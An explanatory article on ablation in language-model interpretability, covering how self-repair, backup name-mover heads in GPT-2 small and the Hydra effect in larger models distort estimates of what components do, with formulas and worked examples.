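# Self-repair and backup components: how compensation distorts ablation evidence in language models

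## What ablation measures and how compensation distorts it

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher replaces the part's output with something uninformative while the network runs, and measures how much the network's performance on a task drops. A large drop is evidence that the part matters for the task. In language models, a small drop is much weaker evidence that the part doesn't matter, because other parts often change their own output in ways that make up for some of the loss. This change is called compensation, and its measured size is called self-repair.

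### How a transformer builds a prediction

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token. Each layer adds to that vector in two ways. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons, processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, and that does no processing itself. The paper also shows that the heads within a layer work independently, each adding its own vector. A component is any part that adds its own output to this sum, whether a head, an MLP layer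 or a single neuron. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads add to its residual stream alongside the MLPs.

After the last layer the model rescales the final vector, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a further function (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum as well:

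$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i w_t \cdot c_i + b_t$$

Here $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last position, $w_t$ is the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to token $t$, $b_t$ is a constant and $S$ is the normalisation factor. $S$ depends on the size of the whole vector, so the contributions are not quite additive. Researchers usually handle this by fixing $S$ at its value from the unaltered run.

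Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little on its own. Some researchers subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. Others use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus that of a chosen wrong one. The standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences and found an average logit difference of 3.56 between the correct name and the repeated one. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

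A circuit is a subset of components, with their connections, that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. Researchers first studied circuits by reading weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier and found, for instance, that the strong positive weights from early curve detectors into a later one were arranged along a curve. Elhage and colleagues also analysed weights, in transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, where they could multiply the weight matrices out into separate paths from input to output. MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, proved much harder to analyse this way. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small mainly by intervening on activations, the vectors that components produce during a run, and identified a circuit of 26 heads for the IOI task. Such interventions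 are now a main form of evidence about circuits, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls them the backbone of the field. However, *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component's importance during a run does not by itself establish that its own parameters implement the ability.

### What to put in the component's place

Later components need some vector as input, so a researcher who ablates a component has to choose a replacement for its output.

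Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, but zero has no special meaning inside the network. Later components may rely on the component's average output as a fixed offset, and zeroing removes that offset along with the information. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) add that zeros typically put a network outside its normal range of activations, unless it was trained with layers randomly dropped.

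Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which helps solve the task, because this is true of all those sentences. They also averaged within each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

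Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from a run on a different input. McGrath and colleagues consider this probably the most principled option, since every replacement is a vector that the component really produces. The measurements are noisy because one replacement may happen to favour the right answer and the next may not, so they used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement. Resampling runs the network on each replacement and averages the effects, whereas mean ablation averages the outputs first and runs the network on that average. These procedures can give different results because the network is nonlinear.

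Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its usual activations than zeroing does, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places zeroing and mean replacement on a common scale as different doses of one intervention, some well outside the normal range. An ablation result, and any compensation that appears in it, is therefore always specific to the replacement used.

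### Activation patching, path patching and freezing

Resample ablation is one use of activation patching, a broader method in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of, say, one MLP layer. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. If "Rome" becomes less likely relative to "Paris", the layer carried information about which landmark the sentence mentions. This test does not detect components that only register that the text is English, or that a place name should follow, because both prompts share those features.

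Patching can run in either direction. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and copying normal activations into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity. Compensation interferes with this test because a component may produce the behaviour in the intact model and still be unnecessary, if another component produces it when the first is ablated.

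Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything downstream. Path patching changes it only along chosen routes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states the relation formally: overwriting a component's output is the same as overwriting all its outgoing connections at once, so patching one connection is the more surgical operation. To measure how a head *h* influences some later receiver, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

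1. They run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and record all activations.
2. They run the original sentence again with *h* set to its output on the altered sentence and every other attention head held at its original output.
3. They note what the receiver would have computed in that run.
4. They run the original sentence a last time, give the receiver the value from step 3, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

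When the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the result is the influence of *h* on the prediction through paths that bypass all other heads. The name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, were found this way.

Freezing a component means holding it at its original output, as in step 2, so that it cannot respond to the ablation. The choice of which components to freeze affects which routes count as direct. Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let MLPs and normalisation recompute, so a "direct" route in their experiments may still pass through an MLP. A stricter definition of directness requires freezing the MLPs too.

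Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case in which path patching distinguishes two arrangements that ordinary patching may not. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A writes to the output directly, and B reads A's contribution and boosts or partly cancels it. Overwriting A everywhere can have the same effect in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second. When B partly cancels A's contribution, the second arrangement is also one way compensation arises.

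Freezing also gives a causal test of compensation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in the IOI task, in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected heads that had responded to it at their original output. Freezing these heads increased the loss in all six models, so their response had been reducing it.

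### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to a logit when every other component's output stays the same. It is the component's own term in the sum above, with $S$ fixed, so calculating it requires no ablation. Only outputs at the last token position can have a direct effect, because outputs at earlier positions can reach the prediction only through an attention head. An ordinary ablation experiment measures the total effect, which is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and everything downstream recomputes.

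McGrath and colleagues express the two in the notation of causal inference, where "do" means forcing a variable to a value whatever its usual causes would have made it. Let $u$ be the prompt, $Y$ the logit, $Z$ the component's output, $z'$ the replacement, $M$ all the other components, and $m(u)$ their original outputs on that prompt. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{change in direct effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z',\, M=m(u))) - Y(u)$$

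The only difference is that the second line freezes $M$. Zero ablation removes the component's whole term from the sum, so the change in direct effect is the direct effect with its sign reversed.

For most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that ablation had a smaller total effect than direct effect, because later layers made up for part of the loss. They named this response the Hydra effect. They had expected the total effect of ablating a helpful component to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also break later components that depend on it. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary" and supplies information that a later head needs to add another 0.3, ablating the first head should lower the logit by 0.8 if nothing compensates.

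Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the discrepancy into a measure:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the total effect and the second is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. In the paper's example, an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which has a direct effect near zero, so the change in direct effect is about −0.5. The logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing downstream responded, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means downstream changes offset three fifths of the loss.

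Other outcomes for the same head show how the scale works:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation; the ablation appears to do nothing |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection; the correct token scores higher without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |

The last row matches the natural expectation. Rushing and Nanda do not count it as any kind of repair, because the ablation makes later components perform worse and the total loss exceeds what the head itself had been adding. But if the ablated component was lowering the correct logit, a negative value can indicate compensation. For example, if a head with a direct effect of −0.5 is removed and the logit rises by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, because later changes have offset part of the gain.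 Interpreting the sign of self-repair therefore requires knowing the sign of the direct effect.

Self-repair is also a net figure. If one later head adds 0.4 in response to an ablation and another loses 0.1 because it no longer receives its input, the formula returns 0.3. A value near zero can occur either because the downstream network did not react or because large reactions cancelled out.

The measure is least informative for components that work mainly through others. In the IOI circuit, some heads contribute little to the logits directly and instead steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. Ablating such a head barely changes its direct effect, so the measure counts nearly the whole loss as downstream breakage, even though the name-mover heads would be expected to do worse without that guidance. If another component partly replaced the guidance, the loss would be smaller,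 but the formula would still give a negative value. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that they study only the repair of direct effects.

Compensation can change how components that write to the output rank under ablation. The head above has a direct effect of 0.5 but a measured loss of only 0.2 when ablated. Suppose a second head has a direct effect of 0.3 and no self-repair, so ablating it produces the full loss of 0.3. The second head therefore ranks higher by ablation, although the first adds more to the prediction in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer depends on whether one wants to know what the model does when intact or which components it could do without.

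### Three kinds of compensation

Compensation happens in three ways. First, backup heads that contribute little in the intact model, such as the backup name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues found, add more to the correct logit once the usual heads are gone. Second, some later components suppress a token that earlier components predict, and they subtract less from its score when the earlier contribution disappears. Third, if the ablation shrinks the final vector, normalisation divides everything that remains by a smaller factor $S$, so the surviving contributions to the logit grow even though no other component has changed its output.

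All three can occur in the same ablation. Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten retrieval heads that contributed most to the answer in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and compared the fall in the logit difference with the direct effect they had removed. The gap between the two, which is the self-repair, was 0.97 logits. Heads that suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of it by suppressing less, and the net response of all other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 may include release as well as takeover, because Gupta and colleagues counted release only in the suppressing heads they had identified beforehand. An MLP neuron that stopped cancelling the answer would have been counted in the same total as a backup head that started to supply it.

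## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research reported the first known case of compensation in a language model in November 2022, in their study of the IOI task. They had found three heads that seemed to write the answer. To check whether they had missed any, they ablated all three together, and GPT-2 small still favoured the correct name almost as strongly as before.

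### The circuit

Wang and colleagues made the test sentences by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects, each one token long. GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of the sentences. To solve the task, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

To find out how the model does this, they worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 means layer 9, head 6. Both counts start at 0, so the last layer is layer 11. The roles below refer to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

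| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
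| Name-mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name-mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply "Mary" after an ablation of the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path-patching each head in turn along its direct routes to the logits. The altered sentences contained three unrelated names, and the researchers averaged the effect over more than 200 sentence pairs. Only a few heads, all in the final layers, had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads had been raising it, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it.

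Further tests supported the idea that 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names. On average they gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name, and the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score. To test the heads' weights directly, the researchers took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would output if it attended only to that position. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

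### The knockout

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads with similar functions, which suggested that there might be more name movers than the scan had found. Wang and colleagues therefore mean-ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 from an average of 3.56.

The first scan could not have predicted this because it held every other head at its original output, and so measured each head's contribution only while the name movers were intact. The researchers then repeated the scan with the three name movers still ablated, patching each remaining head along its direct routes to the logits and comparing the results with those from the intact model. Several heads that had made small positive contributions were now the main contributors. The two negative heads lowered the correct name's score less than before, and 10.7 now raised it.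 *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later attributed 39% of the repair on the same task to these two heads.

Some of the heads that now helped were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight with effects above 2% and called them backup name-mover heads. They describe this cutoff as arbitrary and say the exact choice of heads makes little difference to the circuit's behavior. The count of eight therefore depends on the cutoff, and weaker contributors may fall below it.

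Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have responded to the knockout. They run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9, which are in the same layer, and before 10.0, so ablating those three heads leaves the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 unchanged. If their measured effect grew, the increase must have come from later MLPs or from normalisation, because this form of path patching recomputes both. The other six are in layers 10 and 11, where they can receive the output of the layer-9 name movers.

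### What the eight heads did before the knockout

Only half of the backup heads looked like name movers in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attended to the correct name and copied it.

Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to "Mary" and to the first "John", and copied both. Raising both logits by similar amounts barely changes the logit difference, so such a head can be active on every sentence and still appear to contribute nothing. Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and mostly raised the logit of "John", the wrong answer.

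The paper's descriptions of head 9.7 disagree. The head attended to the second "John", which the main text describes it as copying, but the appendix describes it as writing negatively. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this variety thoroughly.

When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, they found that the eight heads already had a combined direct contribution of 0.57 in the intact model, which rose to 1.68 after the ablation.

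### Faithful but incomplete

The backup heads exposed a weakness in the usual way of judging a circuit, which is to run it alone and measure its performance. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with every head outside the circuit $C$ mean-ablated, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model $M$. A circuit is faithful if the gap between the two is small. The gap for the 26-head circuit was 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56.

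Wang and colleagues use an imaginary model to show that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose the model contains two identical and separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either one does. $C_1$ alone performs as well as the whole model, so it is perfectly faithful, but it omits half of the mechanism. A researcher can expose the omission by removing the heads of $C_1$ from both the proposed circuit and the model. The proposed circuit then fails because nothing remains of it, while the model still succeeds using $C_2$.

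The completeness criterion generalises this test. A researcher picks any set $K$ of the circuit's heads, removes it from both the circuit and the model, and measures the gap that this leaves between them:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Wang and colleagues call this gap the incompleteness score. In a complete circuit, the score stays low whichever heads $K$ contains, because removing them affects the circuit and the model similarly.

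A smaller "naive" circuit for GPT-2 small leaves out the 26-head circuit's backup and negative heads, along with some of its induction and duplicate-token heads. Its performance is within 0.1 of the full model's, so by faithfulness alone it is at least as good as the 26-head circuit. But when the name movers are knocked out, the full model loses only 5% of its performance, while the naive circuit has no other heads that move names. Knocking out random sets of heads and whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete.

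The 26-head circuit passed both of those tests. It has about 67 million possible subsets, too many to check individually, so the researchers also searched for subsets with high incompleteness scores. Starting from an empty set $K$, they repeatedly drew ten heads at random from the circuit and added the one that most increased the score. The worst sets scored up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. (This matches the faithfulness percentage by coincidence.) For these sets, the circuit's performance is almost no guide to how the model performs when the same heads are knocked out.

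The sets were hard to interpret. One combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The naive circuit scored about as badly under the same search, so adding the backup heads closed the known gap but not others. An incompleteness score doesn't identify which components are missing. The completeness tests removed only attention heads, so they don't show how much MLPs contribute to the remaining gap.

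A companion criterion, minimality, asks whether every head in a circuit is needed. Backup heads would fail a simple version of it, because removing one of them while everything else is present changes very little. Wang and colleagues therefore required only that each head matter after the removal of some other set of heads. For most of the backup heads they removed heads from the circuit cumulatively, which gave the following series:

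| Head removed | Logit difference before | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The starting value is lower than the 3.10 that 87% faithfulness implies, so the changes are more informative than the absolute levels. Removing the three name movers lowered the circuit's logit difference by 0.51, and then removing six backup heads lowered it by another 1.30. The order of removal affects the size of each change, because heads removed later have fewer others left to compensate for them. Removing head 9.6 raised the logit difference, so the remaining heads more than compensated for its loss.

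Removing head 11.2 caused the largest single fall, 0.42. In the intact model, this head mostly favoured "John". If it had still been doing so, removing it should have caused a rise. By this point in the series, it had evidently switched to supporting "Mary".

### What triggers the backup heads

Wang and colleagues did not explain how the backup heads come to respond. McDougall and colleagues studied this through the model's weights. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier position, and it attends most where the two match. The name movers write to the residual stream at the last position of the sentence. Heads in later layers compute their queries from that stream, so a name mover's output can change where they attend.

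The researchers calculated the direction of this influence for pairs of heads. Let $e_i$ be the vector that represents name $i$ after the first MLP layer. Let $W_{OV}$ be the matrix that a name mover applies to whatever it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ the matrix that a later head uses to match queries with keys. Then

$$M_{ij} = (W_{OV}\,e_i)^\top\, W_{QK}\, e_j$$

measures how much the later head's attention to name $j$ rises or falls when the name mover has copied name $i$. The entries that matter most are those with $i = j$, where the name mover has copied the same name that the later head might attend to.

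McDougall and colleagues calculated $M$ for the 141 names in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. For each name, they ranked the $i = j$ entry among the 141 values in its column, then took the median rank over all names. A median near 1 means that the later head attends more to names the name mover has copied, and a median near 141 means that it attends less to them. The negative heads attended more to copied names, while the backup heads attended less to them.

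This explains the knockout without any component having to detect damage. In the intact model, 9.9 copies "Mary" to the last position, and its output makes the query of a head such as 10.10 a poorer match for "Mary". Ablating 9.9 removes that influence, so the backup head attends to "Mary" more and, because it copies what it attends to, raises the score of "Mary". The calculation considers one pair of heads at a time and leaves out everything else in the residual stream, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size on a real sentence.

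It also doesn't identify which part of the name mover's output the backup heads respond to. An obvious candidate is the part along the unembedding direction of "Mary", which raises the logit for that name. If backup heads responded to that part, they would contribute less whenever any earlier component had already predicted the name.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by removing the component along the unembedding direction of "Mary" from the outputs of the name movers and head 10.7. They then fed the edited outputs into the queries of later heads, with the normalisation factor fixed. This had little effect on most backup heads' contributions to the logit difference, so the signal that suppresses these heads must lie largely in the rest of the output vector.

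A second experiment supported this. The researchers added the output of head 9.9, at varying strengths, to the input from which later heads compute their queries. For the negative heads, adding only the part along the unembedding direction was enough to increase their attention to "Mary". If backup heads used the same information in the opposite way, their attention should have fallen steadily as that part grew, but it did not. A researcher who reads the residual stream only in terms of the tokens it predicts would therefore miss most of what triggers the backup heads. The study did not establish what the rest of 9.9's output encodes.

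### How far the label "backup" fits

Backup name-mover heads seem to have uses besides replacing parts that fail, including some copying unrelated to names or ablation. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens that repeated halfway through, most of the backup heads raised the score of the correct next token. To explain the backup behavior, they guessed that dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to such failures.

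Rushing and Nanda observe that the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text while the model is intact. They also find that these heads start to move names in the IOI task if a researcher replaces the residual stream they normally receive with the earlier one that the name movers read. On this account, both groups respond to the same input, but the name movers come first, and their output makes the later heads less likely to move names.

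Rushing and Nanda mention these results briefly, without figures, in support of a hypothesis they call speculative, so it is unclear how often or how strongly the backup heads move names on ordinary text. Substituting the earlier residual stream is also a drastic change, equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP in between. It shows that the backup heads can move names, but not that the name movers' output is what normally stops them, for which the evidence comes from the weights.

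The eight backup heads do not all respond alike. *Interpretability in the Wild* treated them as one class, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gradually replaced the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 with their outputs on a sentence in which the two names were swapped. Heads 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9 responded in proportion to the replacement, while 10.1 and 10.6, which are among the heads that most resemble name movers, showed no measurable response. Head 10.0, a name mover, responded in the same direction as the four backup heads. Because the test left 10.0 in place and substituted a competing name, it did not repeat the original knockout, and 10.1 and 10.6 may still respond when all three name movers are removed.

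"Backup" is therefore a reasonable term for what several of these heads do on IOI sentences after researchers ablate the name movers, but it describes their overall purpose poorly. Whether a head counts as a backup depends on the task and on which other heads have been removed, and the same head may be a main contributor to the model's prediction on another sentence.

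## The Hydra effect and how much is repaired in larger models

The evidence for backup name movers came from one narrow task in one small model. In July 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that later layers regularly offset the loss of an earlier one in a model about fifty times larger than GPT-2 small. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda measured the same kind of response for single attention heads on ordinary text. Repair was common and usually partial in both studies. It looked fairly regular for whole layers on factual prompts, but very irregular for single heads on ordinary text.

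### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements built to test ways of editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt gave a subject and a relation and left the model to supply the answer. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball".

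For each prompt, the researchers measured the logit of the intact model's most likely next token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For every attention layer (all its heads together) and every MLP layer, they compared the direct effect of the layer's output at the last position with the total effect of resample-ablating it.

The two measurements were poorly correlated except in the late layers. Early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, which makes sense if they mainly supply information to later layers. For most prompts and layers, however, the direct effect exceeded the total effect, which suggested that later layers were compensating.

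To find out where this happened, the researchers calculated the direct effect of every layer in the intact model, ablated one layer, and recalculated the direct effects. Layers before the ablated one cannot change, because information only flows forward. Any change in a later layer is a response to the ablation. The ablated layer's own direct effect fell to about zero on average, although it varied a lot between replacement prompts.

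In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, which contributed strongly to the predicted token in the intact model. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many MLP layers also changed. Several of them had lowered the logit of the predicted token in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The researchers call this lowering erasure, meaning that a later component cancels part of what an earlier one has written.

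In this example, layer 20 clearly restored some of the lost logit. Layer 18 may also have been writing information for later layers to use, but direct effects don't show whether it was, or whether layer 20 supplied that information too. The researchers say that finding out would require ablating several layers at once.

### The compensatory effect

The researchers described individual examples like this one as largely anecdotal, so they went on to ablate every layer on every prompt. They summarised each response as a single number, the compensatory effect, which adds up the changes in all later layers. For an ablation of attention layer $k$ it is

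$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l)$$

Here $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the direct effect after the ablation minus the direct effect before it. The MLP sum starts at $k$ because each layer's MLP comes after its attention heads and can respond to their ablation. The formula has no separate term for the final normalisation.

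Suppose an attention layer has a direct effect of 1.0. Ablating it raises a later attention layer's direct effect from 0.3 to 0.7 and an MLP layer's from −0.5 to −0.2. The compensatory effect is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the layer's direct effect on each prompt to the compensatory effect of ablating it. The closeness of the fit measures how predictable compensation is, and the slope measures how complete it is. A slope of one means that later layers fully restore the loss. The fit was best at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures predictability rather than the share of the loss repaired, since a model that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would give a perfect fit with a slope of 0.1.

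The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so ablating these layers still lowered the logit on average. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablation alone would therefore measure less than a third of such a layer's contribution.

The type of compensation also changed with depth. After ablations of earlier layers, much of the response came from later attention layers contributing more. After an ablation at layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor of the total, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure, from the layer with the most predictable compensation, therefore reflects very little takeover by attention layers, even though the name "Hydra effect" refers to heads that grow when others are cut off.

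### Two toy functions

McGrath and colleagues used two very simple functions to show why takeover and reduced erasure are easy to confuse. Let $u$ be the input, let $x$ be a component that copies it, so that $x = u$ in the intact model, and let $f$ be a later component. The output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

An ablation sets $x$ to zero. One way to make the output immune to this is erasure:

$$f(x,u) = -x$$

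The other is self-repair in the narrow sense, where one component takes over from another. Here $f$ adds nothing when $x = u$ and adds $u$ otherwise.

The following values result:

| | $f$ when intact | $f$ after ablation | Output when intact | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ |

In both cases $x$ has a direct effect of $u$ and a total effect of zero, and the compensatory effect, which is the change in the later component, is $+u$. The cases differ only in what $f$ was doing before the ablation. The finding of no total effect is accurate for erasure, because $x$ never had any net influence on the output, but misleading for self-repair, because $x$ was producing the entire output.

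The functions also require different inputs. Erasure requires only $x$, whereas self-repair requires $u$, so the later component must be able to compute the answer without the earlier one. Real layers do some of both, and each only incompletely. Even so, the example shows that measured compensation has to be interpreted alongside what the responding layers contribute in the intact model.

### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

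Researchers usually build circuits out of individual heads, and factual prompts are a small part of what a language model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated attention heads one at a time in Pythia-1B, using 1 million tokens from The Pile, the text collection the model was trained on. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text from The Pile and recorded the change in the logit of the token that actually came next.

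For many heads in Pythia-1B, including some in the last layer, ablating the head lowered the logit on average by less than the head's direct effect. Pythia-1B runs each layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the heads in the last layer, and only the final normalisation can have offset their loss.

Averaging self-repair over all tokens reveals little about what happens when a head is useful, because most heads have a substantial direct effect on only a small share of tokens. A head that copies names, for instance, may contribute almost nothing to a passage of computer code. On such tokens there is hardly anything to repair, and small unrelated changes dominate the measurement. Rushing and Nanda therefore also calculated average self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

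On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of the tested models showed repair. The models included GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B, with the larger ones tested on less text. The amount of repair varied considerably between heads, even within the same layer.

The 2% filter limits the averages to tokens on which each head is most active, and these tokens may be easier to repair than most. When one head strongly predicts the right token, other components are probably predicting it too. Rushing and Nanda point out that this makes the final normalisation more likely to offset the loss of that head.

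### How irregular the repair is

Repair also varies widely between tokens, which averages obscure. Rushing and Nanda looked at four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but on any given token the repair could be much smaller or larger than the head's direct effect. Heads 23.1 and 20.14 showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the result of the ablation. Head 20.14 had large direct effects on some tokens, so later changes may have offset nearly all of its contribution.

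On some tokens, the repair was larger than the contribution it replaced, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. A researcher who examined only those tokens could conclude that the head had been harming the prediction, even though it had been adding directly to the correct logit.

This variability makes it hard to state how much is repaired. Dividing self-repair by the head's direct effect gives misleading percentages when the direct effect is small. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 and the logit happens to rise by 0.09 after its ablation, the repair is 0.10, or 1,000% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda therefore give no overall percentage, and note that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" does not hold for individual heads.

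The same researchers informally observe that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired at all. But previous-token heads work mainly through other heads, and the measure is least informative for heads that do.

### What the two designs can support

The two studies differ in several ways at once, so their results are hard to compare directly:

| | McGrath and colleagues | Rushing and Nanda |
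|---|---|---|
| Ablated part | A whole attention or MLP layer | One attention head |
| Text | 1,209 factual prompts | Up to 1 million tokens of ordinary text |
| Logit measured | The intact model's top prediction | The token that actually came next |
| Models | One, with 7 billion parameters | Several, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families |
| Amount repaired | About 70% at middle layers | No single percentage |

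Layer ablations can show where in the network compensation happens, but not which heads are responsible or whether the same heads respond on different prompts. McGrath and colleagues list both as open questions. Their prompts all require the same kind of factual recall, which probably makes the compensation more regular, and their results give little reason to expect 70% repair on other tasks.

The head measurements are stronger evidence that compensation is a general feature of these models, because they cover the kind of text the models were trained to predict. They also apply more directly to circuit research. However, a single head may perform several functions across a million tokens, and its average measurement can combine functions that later components repair with others that they don't.

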